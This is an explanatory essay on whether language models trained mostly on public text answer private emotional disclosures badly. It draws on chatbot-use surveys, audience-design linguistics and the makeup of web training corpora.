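# How language models trained on public text respond to private disclosures

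## How assistants are trained, and what people tell them in private

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of existing text. Much of that text is public, meaning that people wrote it where someone other than the addressee could read it, such as in articles, posts and forum replies. In private, people also tell chatbots about guilt, grief, suicidal thoughts and things they have told nobody else. According to the mismatch argument, training on public text makes models respond badly to such disclosures.

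In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that his father died in March. He has told the whole family that he was in the room, but he had gone home to sleep and ignored the hospital's call. The chatbot might offer condolences, explain that guilt is a common part of grief and that many people miss the moment of death, suggest a bereavement group or a letter to his father, and give a helpline number. This would be a good answer on a forum, where hundreds of people with similar troubles may read it later and the suggestions have to cover their cases too. It would also show those readers that its writer is kind and responsible.

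Another reply is much shorter: "So since March you've had to keep telling people you were there. What do you think about when you think of the phone?" This would be no use to a forum reader who had lost their own father. A friend talking with the man might well say it, because the friend can wait for his answer and give advice later or not at all. It isn't obvious which reply would help him more, since he may have wanted the helpline.

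A private disclosure is personal information that someone tells one chosen listener and does not intend others to know. An onlooker is anyone who can read or hear an exchange that is not addressed to them. Speech or writing is performative when its author shapes it for how it will look to onlookers. Performative writing can still be sincere (the forum writer may be truly sorry about the father). This use of the term is unrelated to the philosopher's "performative utterance", in which saying the words performs the act, as in "I promise". A chat with an assistant has no onlookers that the user can see, although the company's systems store and sort the messages.

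Replies also differ in whether they validate or endorse, and their tone can hide this difference. A reply validates when it tells the man that his feeling is understandable, and endorses when it agrees with his account of events or of who is to blame, for instance that he abandoned his father or that a nurse should have warned him. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, scored almost 9,000 model replies to distressed posts for comforting and for endorsing, and found the two nearly unrelated (correlation 0.04).

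### From predicting text to answering people

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a forum thread in the appropriate style.

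This procedure rewards likely text, whether or not it would help anyone. If a researcher gave a freshly pretrained model the man's message under a forum heading, the model would continue with whatever tends to follow such messages on forums, which could be a stranger's advice or a second post by the man.

Post-training is all the later training that turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually show the model example conversations, then apply preference training, which rewards the answers that people or other models rate more highly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, describes how the company identified the ways users push back against Claude's relationship advice, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. The company built artificial scenarios from those patterns and had the model write two answers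 to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the model followed the company's "constitution", a written statement of how Claude should behave. When people do the rating instead, they are often onlookers in the sense above, because they read an answer addressed to someone else.

Post-training produces the assistant persona, the fairly stable character in which the model answers, with a name, a manner and things it will decline to do. Instructions can shift this persona. Chi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 2,991 posts under three conditions: with no persona instruction, with two sentences casting it as the writer's close friend, and with two casting it as the writer's licensed therapist. Replies under both personas offered more comfort than the default replies. The friend replies also offered more endorsement and fewer new ways of seeing the situation, while the therapist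 replies offered less endorsement and more new ways of seeing it. The posts came from Reddit forums for venting and advice, where anyone could read them, so they only approximate private disclosures.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Surveys and chat logs produce very different estimates of how common it is to seek emotional support from AI. Surveys count everyone who has ever done so, so their figures are large. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. According to its preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, 29.3% of 584 adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of such use, but people who tend to avoid depending on others were less likely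 to turn to AI even when distressed. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, specified that the respondents lived in Israel and were asked whether they had done this at least once, which means the figures include both people who tried it once and people who do it daily.

The Israeli sample also left out people who do not use AI, so surveys of the whole population give lower figures. One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), and 4% use them for companionship, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the same research. Since 51% of US adults do not use chatbots, that one in ten amounts to roughly a fifth of users, which is not far from the Israeli result. The share of adults who use chatbots for emotional support is higher among those under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research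 Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on interviews from February 2026.

Wording and sampling probably matter too. The preprint *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reports that 24% of US adults use language models for their mental health, more than double Pew's figure for emotional support. The two surveys asked about different things, and "mental health" could include questions about a diagnosis or a medicine that don't involve confiding.

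RAND researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told no one (The Washington Times, 2026). In an interview for *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School put the share at almost one in five, up from one in eight, and said most had not told a parent or doctor. The figures are so close that the two reports may not be independent.

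When companies analyse their own logs, they count messages or conversations, and the shares fall to a few per cent. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes one such study, of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Deming reported in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post on the newsletter forklightning, that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. He contrasts this with a *Harvard Business Review* article that had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That ranking was based on Reddit and Quora posts about people's own use, and what people choose to post about is a poor guide to what they mostly do.

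Anthropic's figures are of the same order. In its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were "affective", which covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In the company's 2026 study, about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. This definition excludes people who want to be heard but don't ask for advice. Because it differs from the 2025 definition, the higher figure doesn't show that the share doubled. Over half of the guidance conversations concerned health and wellness or careers, while only 12% concerned relationships and 11% personal finance. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows personal use rising from about 35% of chats on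 weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people seek more emotional support and ask more medical questions.

The surveys and the logs can both be right. Imagine that 100 users each send 200 messages a month, and 20 of the users each devote 19 of their messages to their feelings. A survey would find that a fifth of users confide in the chatbot. The log would show that 380 of 20,000 messages, or 1.9%, were about feelings.

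The way messages are classified lowers the log figures further. Under OpenAI's published instructions, each message gets one label, based on the last thing the user asked for. A request to compose an apology to one's boss counts as personal writing, and a request for tips on reducing stress counts as health and self-care, regardless of what the user confessed before asking. "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games and role-play. The labels can also overcount disclosures, since a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary counts as relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines a separate label, "Expressing", for messages in which the user voices views or feelings without seeking information or action. About 11% of messages in the 2025 study got this label, but that share doesn't measure disclosure either, since a casual remark about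 one's day would qualify.

The number of people probably matters more than the share of traffic when deciding how models should reply, and even a small share is a lot of messages. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to about 48 million messages a day. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

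### The mismatch argument

The argument depends on all four of its premises. If any of them is false, models might still answer private disclosures badly, but not because their training text is public.

1. *People speak and write differently when onlookers are present.* A chatbot takes the listener's part, so the premise has to hold for people who reply to a disclosure as well as for people who make one. It would be false if people answered the same confession in the same way whether or not others could read the answer. An experimenter can check this by keeping the message and the addressee fixed and changing only who else is there. Differences in spelling or politeness would not be enough to save the premise. It needs differences in what the listener does, such as how soon advice arrives and whether the listener asks anything.

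2. *Most training text comes from people who were writing for onlookers.* A count could refute this, if it turned up a large share of one-to-one conversation in the text that developers use. The count depends on some awkward decisions. Novels and published letters have readers in plenty, yet they are full of people confiding in each other. There is also a question of quantity that a percentage hides, because a small fraction of several trillion words is still more private talk than anyone hears in a lifetime, and it may be all a model needs.

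3. *Models carry that manner into private conversation.* This says both that the replies resemble public writing and that the training text is the cause. The resemblance would fail if, faced with a private disclosure, models answered about as human confidants do. The causal part would fail if pretrained models continued private conversations in a private manner, and the lists and helpline numbers arrived only with post-training. Raters' tastes or a company's caution would then explain the replies better. The cleanest test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in how much private conversation it contains, and to give both the same post-training. That would be expensive.

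4. *This serves the person who discloses worse.* The premise would be false if people who received forum-style replies did as well as those who received a confidant's, or better. The grieving man might get more from the bereavement group than from the question about the phone. Asking people which reply they like is a weak test of this. When Chi and colleagues showed replies to lay raters, the majority vote caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and the raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. A fair test would need to follow what happens to people afterwards, or at least use judges who know what to look for.

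## How people write and speak differently when others are watching

Suppose the man who missed his father's death tells a friend about it in a hospital café. His sister-in-law is sitting with them, two nurses are eating at the next table, and a cousin he hasn't noticed is queueing behind him. The first premise of the mismatch argument implies that he will tell the story differently than he would if he and the friend were alone, and that the friend will answer differently too. Linguists call this adjustment audience design. They have good evidence for it, but most of it concerns the teller, whereas a chatbot is in the friend's position.

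### Audience design

In *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) used "audience design" to mean the way a speaker builds each utterance so that particular listeners can work out what it means. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that both sides know they share. It comes from belonging to the same community, experiencing something together, or what has already come up in the conversation. Anne can mention "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who met dozens of men yesterday, if both of them know that she was present for only one of those meetings.

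Listeners rely on this design too. In an experiment that Clark and Murphy describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan next to his much less famous budget director, David Stockman. When the researcher asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students thought he meant Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 thought so. Both questions used the phrase "this man", and the students worked out which man he meant from how hard he seemed to expect the question to be.

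People write differently in public partly because they share less background with their readers, and not only because they want to look good. The friend in the café can ask "Does your mum know?" and be understood. A stranger replying on a forum has never met the family, and most people reading the reply will know even less, so the stranger has to write in general terms and spell things out. Some public writing that seems performative is probably written that way for readers who lack the background. A chatbot also lacks most of that background, since it usually knows only what the user has typed, but it can ask for more and the user is there to answer.

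Bell (1984) argued in *Language style as audience design* that a speaker's style is mainly a response to the audience. He sorted listeners into four roles according to whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and is talking to them.

| Role | Known to be there | Part of the conversation | Spoken to | In the café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes | The friend |
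| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | The sister-in-law |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No | The nurses |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No | The cousin |

"Onlooker" covers the last three roles. Bell predicted that each role would affect the speaker less than the one above it, and that eavesdroppers would have no effect because nobody can adjust to a listener they don't know about.

He tested the ranking on other linguists' recordings. In Hawaii, Derek Bickerton had recorded a man whose speech ranged between creole and standard English. When Bickerton joined the man's friends as an auditor, the man's use of three grammatical features moved an average of 29% towards standard English. When the man spoke to Bickerton instead of a friend, the shift was 62%. A Swedish study of twelve dialect features found smaller shifts in about the same proportion, 12% when a stranger was listening and 28% when a stranger was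 addressed. Auditors had no effect on some features. In a Northern Irish village, one speaker changed a vowel by 26% when addressing an English visitor but did not change it when the visitor was merely present.

So an auditor has roughly half the effect of an addressee. Bell suggested that the effect might halve again for overhearers, but he had no measurements of them and called the idea "pure supposition". He offered two anecdotes that point in opposite directions. In an Austrian inn, people speaking Hungarian switched to German when a neighbouring table asked them to, but Gaelic speakers in a Scottish bar refused a similar request to switch to English.

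These results show that a silent third party can change how someone talks. But they concern pronunciation, grammar and choice of language, whereas the premise depends on differences in what people disclose and how others respond.

### One message, several audiences

Bell argued that the ranking of audiences reverses in broadcasting and print. A radio interviewer questions a guest, but both usually care more about the listeners at home. Bell's example is Jimmy Carter, whom *Playboy* interviewed while he was running for president in 1976. As the interviewer was leaving, Carter dropped his careful manner and talked about lust using phrases like "shack up". This suited the interviewer, and most of the magazine's readers would not have minded. It upset religious supporters who would never have opened *Playboy* but soon heard what he had said.

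Social media puts ordinary people in Carter's position. Alice Marwick and danah boyd (2011), in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, called the problem context collapse, in which groups that a person would normally talk to separately all receive the same message. If the man posts about his father, his colleagues, his mother and an old schoolfriend may all read the post. He has to find one version that works for all of them, and may settle for something bland. Anyone who replies under the post faces the same audiences, including the mother, who still believes her son was in the room.

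*Mitigating Barriers to Public Social Interaction with Meronymous Communication* (Soliman, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that people hold back in front of an audience. Some keep separate accounts for separate parts of their lives. *Modeling Self Disclosure in Social Networking Sites* found that Facebook status updates contained more self-disclosure when the writer's network was smaller and more tightly knit, with closer ties on average. Writers who scored low on a questionnaire about managing impressions also disclosed more. The analysis was observational, so it can't separate the effect of a small network from the effect of being the sort of person who keeps one.

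The size and variety of an audience may also have different effects. Gil-Lopez, Shen and colleagues (2018) found in *One Size Fits All* that Facebook users with larger networks used proportionally more positive and less negative emotional language, as one would expect if people became more guarded as their audience grew. But users with more varied networks showed the opposite pattern, which is hard to reconcile with context collapse, since the mixing of groups is thought to inhibit people.

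### Involved and informational language

Douglas Biber compared kinds of text in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He counted 67 linguistic features in 481 British texts and used factor analysis to find features whose frequencies vary together. The strongest pattern, his first dimension, runs from "involved" to "informational" language. Involved texts have many first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, present-tense verbs, hedges, questions, and verbs of thought and feeling. Informational texts have many nouns, prepositions, adjectives before nouns, and long words, and they repeat fewer words.

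A text's score is the sum of its standardised counts for the involved features minus the sum for the informational ones:

score = Σ *z*(involved features) − Σ *z*(informational features)

Here *z* is how far a feature's frequency lies above or below its average across all the texts, measured in standard deviations.

An involved reply to the man might be: "I don't think you're awful, I really don't. What do you feel when it rings now?" An informational reply might be: "Persistent guilt after the death of a parent is a common feature of bereavement. Local support groups offer regular contact with other bereaved adults." The informational reply has no question and no pronoun for either person.

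In Biber's texts, face-to-face conversation averaged about 35 on this scale and official documents about −18. Most of this gap has causes other than privacy, since conversation is also spoken, unplanned and interactive, while official documents are none of these. Personal letters, which are private but written, averaged about 20, and interviews, which are public but spoken, averaged about 17. If privacy were the main influence, their averages would be much further apart. The scale is still useful for describing how a reply sounds, and researchers have since scored language models on it, but a reply can be informational without its writer having shaped it for onlookers.

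Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) treat conversation as the fundamental setting for language and describe novels, newspapers and lectures as derived from it. Their reason is that both participants in a conversation are responsible for making sure each utterance is understood. A newspaper writer can't check whether readers have followed. A forum reply falls in between, because the original poster may answer, perhaps the next day, or may never return.

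### What people disclose in public and in private

The closest study to the comparison that the premise calls for is *Managing Impressions and Relationships on Facebook* (2013). Bazarova, Taft and colleagues collected three kinds of message from 79 people: status updates, which go to a general audience; wall posts, which address one friend on a page that others can read; and private messages. Wall posts and private messages are the useful pair to compare because both address one person but differ in who else can see them.

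Bazarova and colleagues found that people used more immediate wording (the kind that makes a writer sound close and involved) in wall posts to friends they knew better, but found no such link in private messages. They suggest that immediate wording in public marks which relationships are closer. This makes sense, because two close friends writing privately have nobody to show. In status updates, people who were most concerned about how they came across used more positive emotion words. These findings are good evidence that people display warmth for onlookers, but weaker evidence about confiding, because people choose what to post publicly and what to send privately, so the messages also differed in content.

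*Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the words television characters used when two of them were talking alone with the words they used when side-participants (Bell's auditors) were present. The researchers concluded from 350,842 utterances that side-participants shift speech from a personal register to a performative one. But the clips come from scripted series, including *Friends* and *House M.D.*, in which every line was written for an audience of millions, so at best the study shows how scriptwriters imagine the difference.

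The difference it found is also very weak, and the finding should carry almost no weight here. The word most typical of two-person scenes was "I've", with a standardised score of 2.54, and the word most typical of group scenes was "happened", at −2.41. Chance alone would push about 12 words in every thousand beyond ±2.5, but only one word got that far. Some of the words may also reflect the setting of *House M.D.*, a Princeton hospital, since "liver" appears on the two-person list and "Princeton" on the group list. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the side-participants and was often wrong. On clips that people had labelled, it scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

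Researchers can also study how onlookers affect what people write by looking at what happens when the onlookers change. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and the company then reinstated suspended accounts and dissolved its Trust and Safety Council. People who posted about their mental health might have expected less friendly readers. In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 824,000 posts from January 2018 to February 2023 in which people appeared to disclose anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder or suicidal experiences. They used a language model to sort the posts into three levels of intimacy. A low-intimacy post might only name a diagnosis, a moderate one described symptoms or daily difficulties, and a high one gave a detailed private account.

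After the sale, the share of low-intimacy posts rose by 13.6 percentage points among people disclosing borderline personality disorder, while the share of moderate-intimacy posts fell by almost as much. The low-intimacy share also rose by 5.1 points for depression and 3.4 for anxiety. Posts about suicidal experiences became more intimate, with the high-intimacy share rising by 2.0 points. When Pal and colleagues compared these changes with a sample of 266,000 general posts, only the shift for borderline personality disorder remained statistically significant.

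Even that shift may not mean that anyone censored themselves. The people who wrote most openly may have left Twitter, and the posts from before the sale cover almost five years, while those from after it cover three months. The comparison sample didn't help much, because nearly all of its posts were already low-intimacy and had little room to become less so. Most importantly, every post in the study was public, so the study can't show how any of these people talked in private. It can only test whether a worse audience makes people less open, which may be true for one group in five.

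### Anonymity and the absence of a human listener

An audience does not always make people more guarded. On anonymous confession forums, people tell thousands of strangers about affairs and thefts they have kept from their families. These forums matter a good deal to the argument because they are public text about private things.

In *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, Pei and Jurgens (2020) measured the intimacy of questions on a large scale. Two annotators picked the most and least intimate questions from sets of four, and their choices gave each of 2,247 Reddit questions a score between −1 and 1. Pei and Jurgens then trained a language model to predict these scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the human scores on Reddit questions it had not seen. They applied the model to 80.5 million questions from Reddit, Twitter, books and films.

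One study of anonymity used 12.5 million Reddit questions to compare accounts with "throwaway" or "anonymous" in their names against other accounts in the same forums. Questions from the throwaway accounts were substantially more intimate. Ordinary Reddit pseudonyms did not have this effect, although a name like "atomiccyle" also hides who someone is. A regular user has a reputation under that name and may want to keep it. Questions from a throwaway account are just as public, but readers can't connect them with anything else the person has written.

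This is an association, and it may partly arise because people who already want to ask something embarrassing have a reason to create a throwaway account. A small field study suggests that anonymity does embolden people somewhat. Soliman and colleagues built a tool that let researchers ask for reading recommendations on Twitter and Mastodon while revealing only chosen facts about themselves, such as being a PhD student in a certain field. The 13 junior researchers who used it for a month said they felt comfortable asking "newbie" questions they would not otherwise have asked, though requests for reading recommendations are much less sensitive than confessions.

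Social distance can also affect how intimate people are. Pei and Jurgens found that on Twitter, close friends and complete strangers asked each other more intimate questions than people who were loosely connected. Psychologists had predicted this from the observation that people confide in strangers on trains. Confiding in an acquaintance is risky because you'll meet them again and they know people you know. All these exchanges were public, so privacy doesn't explain the differences in intimacy.

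In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested whether people disclose more when they believe no human is listening. An animated character on a screen interviewed participants about their health and mental health. Some believed a computer controlled the character, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This is better evidence than the social media studies provide, because the experimenters changed what participants believed about who was there but kept the interviewer's appearance the same.

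Together with the research on throwaway accounts, the experiment suggests that people hold back because of what a particular listener could think of them or do with the information. Onlookers pose this risk, but sometimes the person being addressed poses a greater one. The grieving man might tell a forum of strangers the truth before he told his wife. A chatbot that seems to have nobody behind it removes both risks, so users may tell it things they would keep from both a friend and a forum.

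### How visibility changes the replies

Researchers have studied disclosures more than the replies to them. *Once More with Feeling* points out that Facebook friends who see an emotional post can click "like", leave a public comment, or send a private message. They can also ignore it. The same paper cites earlier research in which tweets about enduring loneliness received fewer responses than others. It is easier to stay silent when a hundred other people could answer than when talking with a friend in person, where silence is clearly a response.

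On sites such as Reddit, votes affect whether anyone sees a reply, and most voters will never know whether it helped the poster. Voting therefore probably favours early advice and discourages questions, but this is an inference from how the sites work, not an experimental result.

For *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Justin Cheng and colleagues (2014) followed commenters in four large news communities. People whose comments were voted down went on to write more comments, and worse ones. Upvotes didn't improve people's later comments or lead them to write more. If votes shape what a forum looks like, it may be mostly because they affect which replies readers see, and much less because people learn from them how to write.

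The best comparison of public and private support is *The Channel Matters* (Yang et al., 2019), which measured self-disclosure in an online cancer community's public forums and private messages. Members disclosed more negative things about themselves in public, although one might expect people to be more guarded there. This was probably because people went to the forums for help, while private messages mostly continued conversations that had started there. Other members' responses fit the expectation better. Disclosure tended to draw disclosure and support from others in both channels, and the effect was generally stronger in private.

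Tim Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied private, one-to-one conversations at a crisis service that works by text message. When someone sent an ambiguous message, the more successful counsellors were more likely to check that they had understood it. A counsellor can do this because the other person is waiting to reply. But these counsellors were trained, and most forum commenters aren't, so onlookers alone can't explain the difference between how the two groups respond.

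Public replies can also be personal. When the junior researchers in the field study by Soliman and colleagues revealed a few facts about themselves, people tailored their public answers to those facts. Forum advice may be general partly because commenters know little about the poster, as the idea of common ground would predict, in which case a detailed post would get more specific advice.

### Private talk is managed too

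The premise would also be weaker if people performed as much in private conversation as in public writing. Erving Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, argued that people manage the impression they make on whoever is present, even if that is one person. For example, waiters drop their dining-room manner when they enter the kitchen, but they still manage the impression they make on the other staff.

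Bell cites a travel agent in Wales, recorded by Nikolas Coupland, who changed her pronunciation to suit each client. With clients from lower occupational classes than her own, she moved about 55% of the way from her usual speech to theirs. She was selling holidays, so she had a strong reason to want clients to like her, whether or not anyone else was watching. Bell expected staff to settle into a "house style" designed for an ideal customer when encounters are short or customers are much alike. In William Labov's study of three New York department stores, the pronunciation of "r" varied twice as much between stores as between sales staff of different ages or races.

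House style makes it harder to infer an audience from the way someone speaks. A shop assistant may use the shop's house style even with one customer in an empty shop. Similarly, if a chatbot answers a grieving man in the tone of a leaflet, he can't tell from the tone whether the chatbot picked it up from text written for onlookers or its developer chose it as a kind of house style for a typical customer.

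People manage the impression they make even in private conversation, as Goffman argued, but they do it differently for one person than for a crowd. When a man confides in a friend at a café, the friend may badly want to seem kind, but can only seem kind to him by responding to what he has said. If the man posts on a forum instead, a commenter can seem kind to hundreds of readers with a reply that he finds useless.

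### How large the differences are

The effect sizes are hard to compare because each study measured something different. The firmest numbers are for pronunciation and grammar, where a silent listener shifted how people spoke by 12% in one study and 29% in another, about half as much as the same sort of person did when addressed. For disclosure, even the direction of the effect varies. Facebook users with small, close networks disclosed more, cancer patients disclosed more negative things in public than in private, and people using throwaway accounts asked the most intimate questions on a site that anyone can read. What these people had to lose explains the pattern better than the number of people watching.

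The evidence suggests that listeners reply more responsively in private, but it comes mainly from one cancer community, and no one there compared replies to the same disclosure while varying who could see them. Premise 1 is therefore well supported as a claim about style, and plausible but barely measured as a claim about how people respond when someone confides in them. Anonymous forums complicate the implications for language models because they contain disclosures about as intimate as anything people tell a chatbot, but strangers write the replies in front of other strangers. Training text from these forums would include many confessions but far fewer examples of how a friend replies in private.

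## How much private conversation the training text contains

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training text, so nobody outside them can measure how much private conversation it contains. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its dataset, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models for anyone to download and described their training text only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

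Premise 2 is that people wrote most training text for onlookers. The best test is to examine open corpora, large collections of text that researchers publish for training models. These draw heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that most commercial models are also trained on.

### What the web corpora contain

HPLT v2 is an open corpus built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Its makers used a classifier to label each page by register, a variety of language tied to a situation of use. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) lists how many tokens of English text carry each of the nine main labels. The shares below are percentages of the nine counts combined, about 2,849 billion tokens.

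| Register | Typical pages | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24.4% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 14.8% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 14.6% |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 | 11.0% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 10.7% |
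| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 3.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1.1% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 0.7% |

These shares are rough because a page can have several labels or none. About 70 billion tokens have both the how-to and informational labels. One subcategory of informational description is listed at 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion listed for the whole category, so the rows can't all have been counted the same way.

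The table has no row for private conversation. Forum threads are conversation, but their writers know that strangers will read them, and interviews and speeches also have audiences. If the corpus contains someone's leaked emails, the classifier put them in another category. Every large category is something people publish, which supports premise 2, but the table can't show whether private conversation makes up 1% of the corpus or 0.001%.

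The way Common Crawl gathers pages suggests that the remainder is small. The foundation's director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that its crawler collects publicly accessible pages and does not log in to any website. This excludes email accounts, direct messages and closed groups, and, according to Stoltz and colleagues, a lot of social media. A private exchange enters the archive only if someone posts it on a public page.

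### Why curators may leave conversation out

Developers train on only part of what the crawler finds. One common way to choose the text is to train small models on different mixtures, give them the same tests, and prefer the mixture whose model scores best. Myntti and colleagues did this with models of 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and averaged the results over nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

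A mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion was among the best. Adding narrative text lowered the average score slightly, and adding discussion forums and then spoken text lowered it much more. Myntti and colleagues suggest that conversation may contain something that harms performance on these tests, or that it may take up room that more useful text would have filled, since every mixture had the same total size. Either explanation would give a curator who wants high scores a reason to leave conversation out.

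None of the nine tests involves answering someone who is upset, so they can't show what a model loses when forums and speech are missing from its training text. Myntti and colleagues say much the same about poetry, which the tests don't measure either. News articles, which are written entirely for a public audience, produced one of the weakest models when used alone, so the scores didn't simply favour public writing over conversation.

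Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, examined what curators keep in more detail. Their tool, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They had the large language model Llama 3.1 405B label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to make it practical to label 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. Among pages that the large model labeled with high confidence, the small model chose the same format about 92% of the time. Comment sections and discussion forums share a format because the language models could not reliably distinguish them.

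They then applied two widely used quality filters, which score every page and keep those with the highest scores. FineWeb-Edu rates pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext rates them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The figures are percentages of all tokens. The last row is a topic, so it overlaps with the formats above it.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
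|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Topic: social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The FineWeb-Edu quality filter roughly halves the share of comment sections and cuts the share of text about family, friends and relationships by nearly three-quarters. The DCLM-fasttext filter raises the share of comment sections by half, doubles that of transcripts and nearly triples that of creative writing. Estimating how much conversation a model was trained on therefore requires knowing which filter its developer used.

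DCLM-fasttext also complicates the causal part of the mismatch argument. The filter prefers text resembling GPT-4 conversations, so it could favour an existing chatbot's manner before post-training begins. If a model trained on the filtered text sounded like a leaflet, that might come partly from earlier chatbots rather than from people writing for onlookers.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of text and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the predicted mixture reduced text about social life from 4.8% of the total to 0.1% and transcripts from 2.5% to 0.2%. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday description, text about social life rose to 6.1%. A developer who cared only about exam scores would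 discard almost all writing about relationships. In practice, developers use many tests, and the predicted mixture for these two together kept text about social life at 5.1%.

### Private talk inside public text

Public text can show people talking in private. Novels and published letters do this, as do memoirs that describe what a dying parent said and how the writer answered. WebOrganizer's transcript category includes films as well as interviews and court hearings. Letters are perhaps the best example, because many of their writers had one reader in mind and didn't know the letters would be published.

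Figures for web text probably understate how much private conversation models are trained on, since developers add books from elsewhere. The Pile, an open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, included a large collection of pirated books until copyright complaints led EleutherAI to withdraw the corpus. Stoltz and colleagues report that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that its use of pirated copies was not. Developers also get forum text by means other than crawling. Google, for example, has reportedly licensed data from Reddit.

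If comment sections are as likely as other pages to be about social life, then comment threads about social life make up roughly 0.4% (8.3% × 4.8%) of the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues labelled. That is 800 million tokens, or perhaps 600 million words, about as many as a person would hear in 80 years at 20,000 words of conversation a day. Some training sets have 20 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as this sample, so at the same proportions they would contain about a hundred lifetimes' worth. The same calculation for creative writing gives a little under a quarter as much.

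These sources differ in how well they show people answering a disclosure. On forums, the answers come from strangers. Novelists write a friend's answer to interest readers, so they are unlikely to show the friend mostly listening for an hour. Often only one side of an exchange of letters survives. A reader could still learn a lot from these sources about how people comfort each other, but would have to allow for how each one differs from real private conversation.

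### Developers' use of chats

The companies also hold many private disclosures in their users' chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside the chatbot because the written policies didn't mention AI training. Anthropic had used chats for training only when users opted in, but an opt-out system took effect on 25 September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

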